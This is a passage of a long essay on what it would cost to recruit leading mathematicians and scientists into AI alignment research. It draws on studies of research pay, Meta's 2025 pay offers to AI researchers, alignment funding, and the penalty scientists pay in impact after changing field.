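A mathematician who moved to alignment would go much further from their current field than the virologist, and we can't work out the cost of that move from these estimates. The estimates imply a starting price of about $330,000 a year. If alignment is three SDs away and each SD quadruples the price, the mathematician would need about $21 million a year. If each SD adds $1 million instead, about $3.3 million would be enough. Myers's data come mostly from shorter moves, so they are little help in choosing between the two.

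Mathematicians may be cheaper to move to new topics than biologists. A single piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and a mathematician needs none. NIH grants pay for research, whereas Colbourn's fellows could keep the money. NIH staff also told Myers that they use these calls to fill gaps in their portfolio, so part of the price may reflect scientists' dislike of the topics, however close those are to their current work. But having to learn new material is also an obstacle. Gautheron (2023) followed 2,094 high-energy physicists from 2000 to 2019 and found that the effort of learning it shaped how they moved between topics.

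The NIH also has an advantage over Colbourn's panel because its calls reach about 140,000 potential applicants, and it needs only a few whose work is already close to the topic. A panel that names the people it wants has to pay them enough to move from their own fields to alignment, however far that is. It might do better to offer each mathematician problems close to their own field, as Levine does, although those problems may have little to do with making AI systems safe.

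Myers found that more productive scientists pursue grants for targeted research, which may more than offset its extra cost.

### Lower pay in return for doing science

Scientists sometimes give up money for the kind of work they like. In a 2004 study, the economist Scott Stern looked at job offers to postdoctoral biologists, many of whom had several. Among offers made to the same person, jobs that allowed more science paid less. The pattern depended on comparing each person's own offers. Comparing offers between people would be misleading, because the most able candidates tend to get offers that are better in every way.

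Scientists differ widely in how much they value publishing, which an average can hide. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept at companies with different publishing policies. Some wanted much more pay to give up publishing, others hardly cared, and a few seemed to regard publishing as a burden. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) then surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering. Of those most likely to look for research jobs in industry, over a third would give up publishing for no extra pay, while some candidates would refuse to at almost any salary.

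Candidates who considered themselves very able, or who had trained at top institutions, wanted more money than others to give up publishing. These were the candidates most like the people Colbourn wanted to recruit. They also cost more to hire when they could publish freely, so a company could not count on getting them cheaply by offering that freedom. This is a problem for Colbourn, who wanted some results to stay confidential, because secrecy would require these candidates to give up something they especially value.

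These people were at the start of their careers and were saying what they would do. A Fields medallist with a permanent post no longer needs publications to get a job. One who published mainly for that reason might now accept secrecy for little extra money, but one who publishes to advance mathematics or to get credit for theorems from other mathematicians might still refuse.

### Changing employer and changing subject

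Huawei recruited four Fields medallists, among them Laurent Lafforgue, but they stayed close to their earlier research. Their hiring is evidence that leading mathematicians will change employer, but not that they will change subject. The huge pay packages of 2025 likewise mostly moved AI researchers from one AI company to another. A fellow on Colbourn's sabbatical, by contrast, would keep a university post and take up a new subject.

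Renaissance Technologies, a hedge fund, is a better precedent because its mathematicians changed both employer and subject. Its founder, Jim Simons, was a distinguished geometer, and Colbourn writes that Simons effectively recruited a top-level mathematics department. Abhinav Kumar, who helped prove which arrangement of spheres is densest in 24 dimensions, gave up an associate professorship at MIT to work there. Trading has little to do with packing spheres, so some excellent mathematicians will take up a distant subject when an employer makes it attractive.

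It is less clear that the money was decisive. Renaissance also offered good colleagues and hard problems, and Colbourn says he would like to know why people went there. Nobody has counted the people who turned Renaissance down. Traders also find out quickly whether an idea makes money, which is the kind of feedback Yudkowsky thinks alignment lacks.

The best evidence on who accepts offers comes from less famous scientists. *Matching or Clashing* (Dreier, Goethner and Lawson, 2025) asked 469 scientists in Germany whether they intended to leave academia for the private sector and whether they had received a private-sector job offer, then checked three and a half years later who had left. Intentions predicted departures best, and an offer made people who already wanted to leave more likely to do so.

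The scientists least likely to leave were those who had an offer but no wish to go. Dreier and colleagues had expected the most settled to be those with neither an offer nor a wish to leave. The result is probably because companies tend to approach scientists with strong records, who often have excellent prospects where they are, and not because the offers made them stay. Most Fields medallists are probably in the same position. But the German offers were for ordinary industry jobs, and $5 million might change some minds.

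Scott Aaronson's move to alignment fits this pattern. Commenters on his blog asked what it would take to get him to work on it, and he soon accepted an offer from OpenAI to do so for a year. Colbourn says a serious offer seems to have been all it took, but adds that Aaronson had long known about alignment.

A recruiter should therefore first find out who is already restless. There may be many more of them than in 2022, given how many young mathematicians in the MIT survey were turning away from academic careers.

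### What an offer can include besides salary

The evidence is strongest for giving scientists freedom. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private foundation, with similarly accomplished scientists on NIH grants. HHMI supports selected scientists for long periods, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction, while NIH grants have shorter review cycles and more specific plans. The HHMI group produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate, and changes in their research suggested they were exploring new ideas.

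Nintil, a blog on science and its funding, calls the effect huge and perhaps too good to be true. HHMI selects a small elite, and even a careful comparison could miss qualities its selectors saw in them. Nintil also doubts the model would work on a larger scale, but this matters little to a funder who wants twenty fellows.

This kind of freedom suits alignment research well, because early attempts will probably fail and a three-month contract leaves no time to try again. But HHMI does not tell its scientists what to study, and a topologist given seven years of complete freedom might keep working on topology. A funder that wanted alignment research would have to choose people who already wanted to do it, or persuade them first.

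When star scientists died suddenly, their co-authors' output fell and stayed lower, which suggests that good colleagues are valuable to a scientist. A funder might therefore have more success inviting a group of friends than one person at a time. Some able people also turn down big companies for riskier, lower-paid work at startups, according to research by Roach and Sauermann described in ESMT Berlin's *Talented scientists and engineers join technology startups for love of the job*.

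The evidence on computing power is indirect. *A taste for science?* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) reports that doctoral students who preferred industry cared more about salary and access to resources than those who preferred academia. Alignment researchers who run experiments on large models need more computing power than most universities can afford. A pure mathematician may have little use for that computing power, but might now be strongly attracted by the chance to work with models like those Alpöge used at Anthropic to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis.

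Funding posts for students and postdocs could also attract professors who worry about their students' careers. Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation, explains in *Steering Science with Prizes* that a new topic needs enough scholars to review and cite each other's work, and that joining before it has them can hurt a career. A tenured professor can take that risk, but would hesitate to impose it on a doctoral student. Funding ten posts along with the professor's own would give those students colleagues and jobs to apply for next. No study has tested how much this would sway a professor.

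Clancy suggests that prizes and other honours can also help, because everyone in a field can see them and they mark a topic as promising. In their 2014 survey, Sauermann and Roach found that people who cared more about recognition from their peers wanted more money to give up publishing. An alignment fellowship could supply some of that recognition, but only once other scientists respected it, so its first fellows would need to be prestigious already.

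Money for a scientist's own causes, such as the scholarships or institute that Colbourn imagined, is the least tested incentive. Colbourn notes that Tao has already won millions in prizes, so $5 million might not be enough to matter. But one forum user he quotes expects that Tao would be curious enough to read some alignment research even if he turned the offer down.

### How an offer can fail

A very large salary may attract many people who want only the money. Suppose a funder approaches 100 brilliant mathematicians, 10 of whom find alignment interesting. The acceptance rates in this table are invented.

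| | $500,000 for a year | $5 million for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Interested mathematicians who accept (of 10) | 6 | 9 |
| Others who accept (of 90) | 2 | 30 |
| Total cost | $4 million | $195 million |
| Cost per interested fellow | about $670,000 | about $22 million |

The larger offer brings in three more interested mathematicians at an extra cost of about $64 million each. Some of the other 30 might become interested once they started, and a retreat beforehand would screen out some of the rest. But if the funder can't tell who is interested, most of the extra money goes to people who aren't interested.

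Sauermann and Roach found that more capable scientists tend to care more about publishing, so a company that saves money by hiring people who don't care about it may end up with weaker staff. A secretive alignment programme could have the same problem.

High pay might also crowd out other motives. A mathematician who would have worked on alignment for a few months out of concern may come to think of it as a job, and stop when the pay stops. Neither the job-offer studies nor the grant studies tested this. The NIH winners drifted away from their new topics, but that may be because they ran out of money.

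An offer can also look disreputable. Colbourn worried that sums normal for footballers might seem outrageous in a university. Accepting could also hurt the scientist's reputation, since colleagues who think AI risk is far-fetched may conclude that she was paid for her opinion. Paying part of the money to her department or to a cause she already supports might make the offer easier to accept.

### What a trial with real offers would need to measure

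Sauermann and Roach described to each scientist several jobs that differed only in publishing policy, and asked what salary they would accept for each job. An alignment funder could start with a similar survey that varies secrecy, length of contract, computing power and posts for students. Each candidate would consider several combinations, so even fifty replies would be informative. The funder should also ask whether candidates already want to change direction, because the German study suggests that this may matter more than the offer.

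People do not always do what they say in surveys, so the funder would then have to make some real offers. Varying the salary at random would be difficult because there are few suitable candidates and many of them know each other. Somebody offered $500,000 would soon hear of a colleague who was offered $5 million. With so few candidates, it would also be hard to tell a real effect from chance. If 3 of 30 people accepted one offer and 9 of 30 accepted another, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. Offering everyone the same salary and varying the rest of the package would cause less resentment, but would need just as many people.

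Acceptances would be only the first result to record. The funder would need to know:

- why people refused, and whether they read any alignment research afterwards
- how far the fellows moved from their earlier work, which Myers's text comparison could measure
- how many would have come for less, or without any offer
- what independent alignment researchers thought of the work, without knowing who had written it or how much they had earned
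- what the fellows were working on five years after the money stopped.

The last of these would take longest, but the NIH grants show why it matters. If the NIH had judged the programme after a year or two, it would have seen the grant winners working on the new topic and counted the programme a success.

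## What top AI researchers cost since 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta offered individual researchers far more than the $5 million Colbourn had suggested. Most of these researchers would go on building more powerful AI, but the offers still matter to an alignment funder because they set the price of hiring some of the people it might want.

### Meta's offers

After Meta fell behind its rivals and its Llama 4 model disappointed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up a laboratory to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every task. Meta put about $14 billion into the data company Scale AI, whose founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's chief AI officer. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) describes Zuckerberg meeting candidates at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe, and cites a Wired report that the top packages reached $300 million over four years. Meta soon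 announced eleven more recruits, seven of whom had worked at OpenAI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Why AI superathletes could be winning $100 million bonuses in Silicon Valley* (2025).

Some candidates said no, at least at first. Zuckerberg phoned Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had just helped found a startup, and offered him about $125 million over four years, according to The Star's *AI researchers are negotiating US$250mil pay packages. Just like NBA stars* (2025). Deitke chose to stay with his startup. IBTimes UK's *AI Whiz Kid Turned Down $125 Million From Meta* reports that Zuckerberg then met him and doubled the offer, and that Deitke accepted after asking his peers, many of whom encouraged him.

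Meta also approached staff at Thinking Machines Lab, a startup run by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. Wired reported offers of between $200 million and more than $1 billion, which no one accepted. TechRepublic's *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed* (2025) notes that Meta disputed the story and said it had made offers to only a handful of people there. The largest reported offer went to co-founder Andrew Tulloch.

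| Recruit | Reported offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoming Pang, head of AI models at Apple | More than $200 million over several years | Joined in July 2025, has since left |
| Matt Deitke | $125 million, then up to $250 million, over four years | Refused, then joined |
| Andrew Tulloch | $1 billion, or up to $1.5 billion with bonuses and stock gains | Refused, joined months later on undisclosed pay, left in September 2026 |

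### Headline figures and guaranteed pay

Startup Daily's *Expat Australian AI founder turns down Zuck's $1.5 billion offer* reports that Tulloch's package would have reached $1.5 billion only with bonuses and stock performance, over at least six years. That is at most $250 million a year, and about a third of it was not guaranteed. Some other deals were reportedly firmer because they included stock that the recruit would own immediately rather than over several years.

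The most repeated figure was $100 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta was offering his staff signing bonuses of that size. Meta's Andrew Bosworth told employees that $100 million was the total compensation offered to some new hires, not a signing bonus, according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Lucas Beyer, who moved from OpenAI to Meta with two colleagues, also denied receiving such a bonus, The Decoder reported. Altman was not a neutral source, since he was trying to keep his staff. Zuckerberg said that many of the published numbers were wrong, but agreed that there was "an absolute premium" for the best people.

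Even heavily discounted, these packages are far above normal pay. *Mark Zuckerberg is determined to build an AI superteam* (Lutz, 2025) puts the pay of Meta's research scientists at $305,000 to $581,000 a year, with a median of about $400,000. Deitke's package, at up to $62.5 million a year, would pay for about 156 scientists at the median.

### Who stayed

Several of the expensive recruits did not stay long. Jiahui Yu, one of the eleven, resigned in August 2026 after 14 months to work on something he considers crucial to humanity's future and almost unexplored. 智东西's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026) reports his departure and Pang's. It also guesses, without offering direct evidence, that Yu's package was worth $100 million.

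Tulloch resigned in September. *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that he waited until Meta had launched its new models and assistant, and still describes Wang as leading the lab where Tulloch worked. Tulloch had turned down a $1.5 billion package from Meta, and the terms he later accepted are secret. A headline such as CTech's *Meta loses its $1.5 billion AI recruit* therefore wrongly suggests that Meta paid that sum for less than a year's work.

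Researchers have continued to move between labs. Staff began leaving Thinking Machines for OpenAI in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Two Thinking Machines co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, left OpenAI in August, Zoph for Google and Metz for Meta, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). Reports of these moves give no salaries, so the 2025 packages are still the best public guide to what top researchers are paid. MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026) describes the hiring of Metz as part of Meta's plan to spend more than $600 billion in the United States over three years.

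### Refusals as evidence about motive

The researchers who refused offers may still have cared about money, although Altman encouraged the opposite reading when he told his staff that "missionaries will beat mercenaries". Those at Thinking Machines also had a financial reason to stay, since their startup had raised about $2 billion in July 2025 and a co-founder's shares might have been worth a great deal. Tulloch went to Meta within months, and Deitke went once the offer had doubled. Their first answers may have meant only that the offer was too low or the timing was wrong.

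Broader data also suggest that people respond to pay, but slowly. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis et al., 2026) linked publications to US employment records for 42,000 AI researchers. The earnings of those who left universities for industry rose by 63% relative to those of similar researchers who moved between universities. Yet only about 3.4% of academic AI researchers made that move in 2021, up from 2.2% about a decade earlier. Among those under 40, 6.6% did. Many of the others may never have had an offer, so we can't tell from these data how many preferred to stay. Small annual flows still add up, and the proportion of AI researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019.

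The resignations may be more useful to an alignment funder than the refusals. In the week Tulloch left Meta, Jacob Cookson resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". Somebody who gives up a well-paid job over safety has shown that money is not their main concern, so a nonprofit would not have to match an AI company's pay to hire them.

### Why one researcher became worth so much

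A researcher's value to a company depends on how much money their decisions affect. Roughly,

value of better judgement = spending it affects × proportional improvement

A researcher's skill is worth more when it is applied to a larger training budget. If a company is about to spend $500 million on training a model, and a researcher who has done it before finds a way to get the same result with 20% less computing power, the company saves $100 million on a single run. The same improvement to a $5 million university project would save $1 million, a hundredth as much.

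Companies may gain even more from a better product than from a cheaper one. Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, told the Inquirer that Meta made a profit of $62.4 billion in 2024. Anyone who could raise that by 10% would be underpaid at $100 million. Goldfarb added that nobody yet knows how transformative AI will be, so it isn't obvious whether top researchers are overpaid or underpaid. Their pay is also small compared with other spending on AI. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta spent $380 billion on AI in 2025 and were expected to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Schneier on Security's *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”*. Deitke's $62.5 million a year is less than 0.1% of what each of the four spent on average in 2025.

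Few people have the relevant experience because only a few companies own enough computers to provide it. CTech has described the elite pool as often just a few hundred people worldwide. Daniela Rus, who directs MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, told the Inquirer that these researchers had trained for years to combine software engineering with the underlying mathematics and make the result work on thousands of chips. When several rich companies compete for the same few hundred people, they can bid pay up towards what each researcher is worth to them.

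Meta probably paid more partly to make up for its weak record in AI, which made some candidates hesitate to join. Another reason to pay more is that a famous recruit can attract others. Amy Anton, who recruits AI researchers for a venture capital firm, told the Inquirer as much, but warned that public bidding can leave existing staff feeling undervalued and that a "trophy case of researchers" is not a team.

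Pay for top AI researchers had been rising for years before the 2025 offers. Akcigit and colleagues found that an AI researcher at the 99th percentile of industry pay earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. Most of the increase came after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin and companies began to compete for the people who could build such systems. At universities, 99th-percentile pay rose only from $301,000 to $392,000 over the same period.

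An alignment nonprofit has much less reason than Meta to pay $62.5 million a year for this kind of judgement, because it has no giant training runs for the researcher to improve. It would be buying the person's ideas about alignment, which may be no better than those of somebody who costs $500,000. The exception is work that depends on knowing how frontier models are trained, where the nonprofit wants the same skill that the companies are bidding for.

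### What alignment work pays

Fellowships are at the bottom of the scale. MATS will pay fellows in its winter 2027 programme $6,400 a month, equivalent to about $77,000 a year, and cover their housing, meals and travel. Fellows who extend get $7,680 a month. Technical fellows can also use up to $16,000 a month of computing power, more than twice their stipend.

Universities pay established researchers better than this, but far less than companies do. Fortune (2025) gives an average of $155,000 for professors, and up to five times as much for people with doctorates in corporate research. Pay is also a problem in government, even for institutes devoted to AI safety. Alexander Berger, who runs the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, says these institutes have struggled to keep staff (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). Axios asked why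 a specialist who could earn tens of millions would choose to work for the American government.

Safety researchers at AI companies can receive shares on top of their salary, and with valuations rising, the shares may be worth more. Nonprofits have no shares to offer. Resolution, an alignment nonprofit led by Geoffrey Irving, says its pay is "well above nonprofit and academic norms" but will not match the equity that leading AI companies offer. Meta's ordinary range of $305,000 to $581,000 is therefore a reasonable guide to the salaries a well-funded nonprofit has to compete with, though equity makes the full pay gap wider.

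### What Resolution's $160 million is for

Resolution started in June 2026 as Sequent and announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving in July. Berger called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (quoted in Pirate Wires, 2026). The grant is more than four times the $36 million that Coefficient gave Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, in November 2025. Resolution went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks, whereas Colbourn could not persuade large funders to try even a two-week retreat.

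Only $108 million of Coefficient's money is certain. The other $52 million depends on both how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Resolution plans to use AI systems to speed up work on alignment theory and careful experiments that accompany it. It wants strong researchers from several areas to work closely together, with enough computing power to run AI reasoning systems and small or medium-sized experiments, but not large training runs. It aims for either greater confidence that advanced AI can be aligned or good evidence of why alignment is hard. Some of the base grant will also go to researchers elsewhere.

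If Resolution spent all $160 million on people costing $1 million a year each, it could pay for 40 people for four years. The same money would not cover two pay packages of $100 million each. The table shows how the number of people falls as the cost per person rises.

| Annual cost per person | Person-years from $108 million | Person-years from $160 million |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 216 | 320 |
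| $1 million | 108 | 160 |
| $5 million (Colbourn's offer) | 22 | 32 |
| $62.5 million (Deitke's package) | 1.7 | 2.6 |

These figures are upper limits, because the grant also has to pay for computing power and administration. If those took a third of the full grant, the rest would pay for 107 person-years at $1 million each, or about 27 people for four years. A recruit paid as much as Deitke would have to contribute more than 60 times as much as one of these researchers. The top 1% of physicists receive about seven times the median number of career citations, so differences in ability of the kind measured so far would not justify that pay.

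### Donations from AI wealth

Philanthropists may soon have much more to spend. Nan Ransohoff, of the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger calculates that if donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give roughly $40 billion, as much as four or five Gates Foundations give. Coefficient expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026 across all its causes, which include global health and farm animal welfare.

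Stan (2026) emphasises in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the $40 billion is a projection, not a pledge. It also depends on both companies completing their planned listings. Nobody knows how much of the money will go to alignment. Berger said he had "basically no idea" how large Coefficient would become, since many individual donors will make the decisions. Even 1% of $40 billion would be $400 million a year, enough for 400 researchers at $1 million each or 80 fellows on Colbourn's terms.

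The same boom could make researchers more expensive. If AI companies' shares do well, donors will have more to give, but the companies will also have more to offer researchers. If the shares fall, researchers may become cheaper just as donations fall too. Another awkward consequence, Stan notes, is that independent scrutiny of AI companies would come to depend on their valuations. A listing might still help recruitment, because employees who have just become rich can afford to take a much lower salary elsewhere.

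### Who philanthropy can still afford

Because of the bidding war, philanthropists can't afford many of the leading builders of AI models, at least those who want the market rate. Even $400 million a year would cover only about six packages like Deitke's. An alignment organisation that needs such people has to find the ones who will accept less because they care about safety, want to publish or dislike where their employer is heading. Offering the freedom to publish may help recruit them. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who left universities for industry published about 65% fewer papers a year, and Sauermann and Roach found that the candidates who thought themselves most able wanted the most money to give up publishing.

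Philanthropy can afford to match the current pay of mathematicians and scientists outside machine learning. Among publishing scientists in all fields, the gap in top pay between industry and universities grew by 75% between 2001 and 2021, compared with roughly 400% in AI. By 2021, a scientist at the 99th percentile of university pay earned about $530,000 in 2015 dollars. An offer of $1 million a year would be a raise for almost all university scientists, and $5 million would be many times their current pay. But getting them to change subject may cost much more than their salaries suggest, if Myers's estimates apply to mathematics at all.

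That advantage may not last, because AI companies now use their models to prove famous theorems and have begun to hire the mathematicians who can direct that work. A number theorist whom Meta had no obvious reason to hire in 2025 could soon be choosing between an alignment fellowship and an offer from an AI company.

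## How established scientists perform after changing field

A scientist recruited to work on alignment starts as a newcomer. She keeps her general ability and some of her methods, but much of her productivity came from knowing one subject well. Researchers call such a move a pivot, and several groups have used publication records to measure how much scientists' performance drops afterward.

### The pivot penalty

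Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, analysed 37 million papers published between 1970 and 2020, and 1.8 million US patents. They measured how far each paper was from its author's earlier work by looking at the journals it cited. For each paper they counted the references to each journal, and they did the same for everything the author had published in the previous three years. Treating the two lists of counts as vectors **a** and **b**, they calculated

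pivot size = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The pivot size is 0 if an author cites the same journals as before in the same proportions, and 1 if none of the journals are the same. An author who used to cite journals A and B equally and now cites B and C equally has a pivot size of 0.5.

Hill and colleagues called a paper high-impact if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. A straight line fitted to papers from 2010 gives a 9.1% chance of high impact at a pivot size of 0 and 2.2% at a pivot size of 1. The slope is negative in 93.5% of 153 fields and has become steeper over time in most of them. The ten exceptions are small fields that together account for 0.18% of all papers. The three largest belong to computer science, where each year's conference proceedings count as a new journal, so researchers can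 seem to have moved when they haven't. This calls for some caution in applying the measure to AI research, much of which also appears at conferences.

When researchers move between broad fields, their average pivot size rises from about 0.5 to about 0.7. Hill and colleagues estimate that this increase goes with a drop of about 40% in the chance of a high-impact paper. Papers with the smallest pivots were also three to seven times as likely as those with the largest to pass the highest citation thresholds, up to the top 0.1%, so switchers do not make up for more frequent failures with a few exceptional successes.

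Some of the penalty reflects differences between researchers who change field and those who don't. When Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers only with that person's other papers, the slope was 45% less steep. Reputation might explain some of the rest, since readers in the new field may overlook a stranger's work. Comparing papers by the same author in the same journal, which should reach similar readers, reduced the remaining slope by 26%, leaving most of it unexplained by reputation.

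The penalty also appeared whether or not a paper had grant funding, a large team or new co-authors. However, larger teams and new co-authors were associated with higher impact overall, so a recruit may still benefit from good collaborators.

Experience seems to help mainly with familiar work. In the 2010 data, a paper with a pivot size of 0 had about a 10% chance of high impact if its author was just starting out, and 13% if the author had been publishing for 30 years. At a pivot size of 1, the chance was about 4% for both. But Hill and colleagues also compared each researcher's papers with that researcher's other papers. Among people who had recently published at the same rate, the penalty for changing field was smallest for the most experienced. The results give a funder no clear reason to avoid older scientists.

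In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of Hill and colleagues' paper thought it had not explored the benefits of pivoting enough and questioned its use of journals rather than fields. Hill and colleagues also find the penalty when they use fields. The first criticism matters more here because they measured the success of individual papers, and a newcomer's paper could help a field in ways that its citations do not reflect.

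### Researchers who were pushed, and some who were free to choose

People usually choose when to change direction, which makes it hard to tell whether moving caused the drop in impact. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at scientists who had repeatedly cited a paper that was later retracted, and who might then need a new line of research. Compared with similar scientists, their average pivot size rose by 0.037 after the retraction, and their chance of a high-impact paper fell by 0.7 percentage points. If the change of direction caused the whole fall, a pivot of a given size reduces the chance of a high-impact paper by more than four times as much as the comparisons within careers suggest.

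This probably understates how well alignment recruits would do. A retraction can damage a scientist's remaining work as well as push her out of her field. Someone who changes field voluntarily can wait for a good moment and pick a problem that suits her.

Covid-19 was closer to what alignment funders hope to create, an urgent new subject that attracted people from everywhere. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers on it from 2020. Larger pivots went with lower impact in 59.5% of the fields that had at least 20 Covid papers, compared with 89.5% of fields for other papers that year. (The papers were too new to have many citations, so this comparison used the record of the journals that published them.)

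In a field with only a few dozen Covid papers, chance could easily reverse the slope. That would push the percentage of fields with a penalty towards 50 even if the true penalty were the same, so the percentage doesn't by itself show that newcomers do better in a new subject. When Hill and colleagues pooled the Covid papers, they still found a penalty.

The economists George Borjas and Kirk Doran compared Fields medallists with contenders, mathematicians who had won other major prizes but not the medal. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award. After that, the medallists published less than the contenders, partly because papers in an unfamiliar field take longer to prepare. According to NBER's *Prizes and Productivity*, a summary of the study, the medallists were more likely to take up topics unrelated to their earlier work, and this explained about half of their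 lower output.

This is partly good news for Colbourn. The Fields Medal comes with only C$15,000, yet winning it seems to make mathematicians more willing to try new subjects, so medallists may be easier to recruit than equally able people without the medal. Borjas and Doran warn that other prizes could have different effects, because mathematicians win it unusually young. The medallists also chose their own new topics, and most presumably stayed within mathematics.

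### How outsiders can still succeed

The studies of scientists who died early seem to contradict the pivot penalty. Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star's death, people who had never worked with the star published more in the star's subfields, and that the increase was largest among the most-cited papers. The number of papers among the 1% most cited in biomedicine rose by 38%, and the number in the next 4% rose by 26%. The number in the least-cited quarter did not clearly change. Most of the growth came from scientists who had done little or nothing in the subfield before, though they were not necessarily new to science.

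One explanation is that these outsiders came from nearby fields. All the subfields were in the life sciences, and half of them contained 58 papers or fewer when the star died. A biologist could enter one and still cite mostly the same journals, which Hill and colleagues would count as a small pivot.

The two studies also make different comparisons. Hill and colleagues compare a paper's success with that of work closer to its author's past research, while Azoulay and colleagues count the papers a subfield receives. Suppose 3% of an excellent scientist's papers normally reach the top 1%, and changing field reduces that to 2%. That is a large drop, but her papers are still twice as likely as the average paper to reach the top 1%, which is what a funder recruiting exceptional people would hope for.

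The outsiders' choice of topics also helps to explain their success. They worked on topics at the centre of the subfield, but the growth came from papers that cited none of its existing literature. They seem to have applied knowledge from elsewhere to questions that others had already identified. This supports giving recruits well-chosen problems that their own methods might solve, but it provides little evidence about whether they could choose the problems themselves.

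Azoulay and colleagues found hardly any sign that stars had kept outsiders away by controlling funding or journals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 stars sat on grant review panels at the National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. There is also weaker evidence that fewer outsiders enter a subfield when its researchers agree closely on questions and methods. Alignment researchers agree on very little, so newcomers should at least find the field easy to enter.

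### Age, early switches and hot streaks

How much there is to learn matters more than age, although Colbourn worried that prizewinners might be too old to adapt. Benjamin Jones, one of Hill's co-authors, found in *Age and Great Invention* (2010) that the age at which Nobel laureates and great inventors produced their famous work rose by about six years over the twentieth century. He attributes much of this rise to people starting later, because each generation has more to learn before it can contribute.

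The trend has reversed at least once. In *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* (2011), Jones and Bruce Weinberg studied 525 Nobel laureates. In physics, the share of prizewinning work done before the age of 30 peaked at 31% in 1923, while quantum mechanics was being developed. By 2000 the share had fallen almost to zero. Quantum mechanics made some of the older physicists' knowledge less useful, and theorists tend to make their discoveries younger than experimenters do. If alignment is in a similar state, a talented graduate student could catch up quickly, and so could a 50-year-old mathematician willing to start again.

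Changing field before building a career seems to be a smaller disadvantage, but still a disadvantage. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (Xiang, David and colleagues, 2026) covers all 171,347 applications to doctoral programmes at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. Applicants whose previous degree was in another subject made up 38.5% of the total. Those making an average-sized switch were 5.3% less likely to get in than applicants with similar grades and backgrounds who stayed in their subject. Those who enrolled also graduated more slowly. At any given time, their graduation rate was 10.7% lower than that of students who had not switched.

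Xiang and colleagues found no clear difference in how much the switchers published or how often others cited them, either on average or among the most successful. This is consistent with Colbourn's idea of approaching prizewinners' graduate students, but switching may still have done harm. If admissions committees set a higher bar for switchers, those who got in may have been more capable than their classmates in ways the records miss, and switching may have kept them from doing better.

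Some of the time spent switching fields may improve a researcher's later work. In a 2021 study of artists, film directors and about 20,000 scientists, Lu Liu and colleagues found that hot streaks, periods in which someone's best work clusters together, were more likely to begin when a person had tried a variety of topics or styles and then concentrated on one. Neither exploring nor concentrating had the same effect alone. Most of the scientists were probably exploring topics much closer together than topology and alignment, but the pattern is a further argument against short contracts, because a fellow who spent a year exploring would have to leave just when it was time to concentrate.

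### Physicists in biology

People who favour recruiting from other fields can cite the physicists who helped found molecular biology. Max Delbrück trained as a theoretical physicist and became interested in biology after hearing Niels Bohr lecture on it in 1932. In 1937 he went to the California Institute of Technology on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship and began studying viruses that infect bacteria.

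Delbrück's most famous experiment, published in 1943, began with a question from Salvador Luria, a biologist trained in medicine. Some bacteria survive a virus and pass on their resistance, and Luria wanted to know whether contact with the virus made them resistant or whether they had already mutated by chance. He thought of growing many identical cultures and comparing the numbers of survivors, and Delbrück worked out the mathematics. If contact causes resistance, the variance in the number of survivors between cultures should be about equal to the mean. If mutations come first, a culture in which one happened early will contain a great many resistant descendants, so the variance will be far larger than the mean. Luria found the larger variance, and he and Delbrück later shared a Nobel Prize with Alfred Hershey.

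Francis Crick had a physics degree and had spent the war designing naval mines when he turned to biology in 1947. He worked out the structure of DNA with the biologist James Watson in 1953, relying on X-ray data from Rosalind Franklin and others. He was 36 and had not yet finished his doctorate, so he is a better example of a gifted newcomer than of an established scientist changing field.

Each man reached his great result about six years after starting full-time work in biology, and each worked with someone who knew the subject better. Delbrück had hoped that living things would reveal new laws of physics, but they did not.

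Delbrück and Crick, physicists who moved into biology, are a biased sample because we remember them for succeeding. Suppose ten such physicists made major discoveries. The success rate would be one in five if 50 had moved, high enough that funders should want to support more moves, but only one in 200 if 2,000 had. Histories of molecular biology describe the successful physicists in detail and seldom count the rest. Xiang and colleagues mention physicists as an example of outsiders enriching a field, but found no sign that researchers in their own data who switched fields were more likely to excel.

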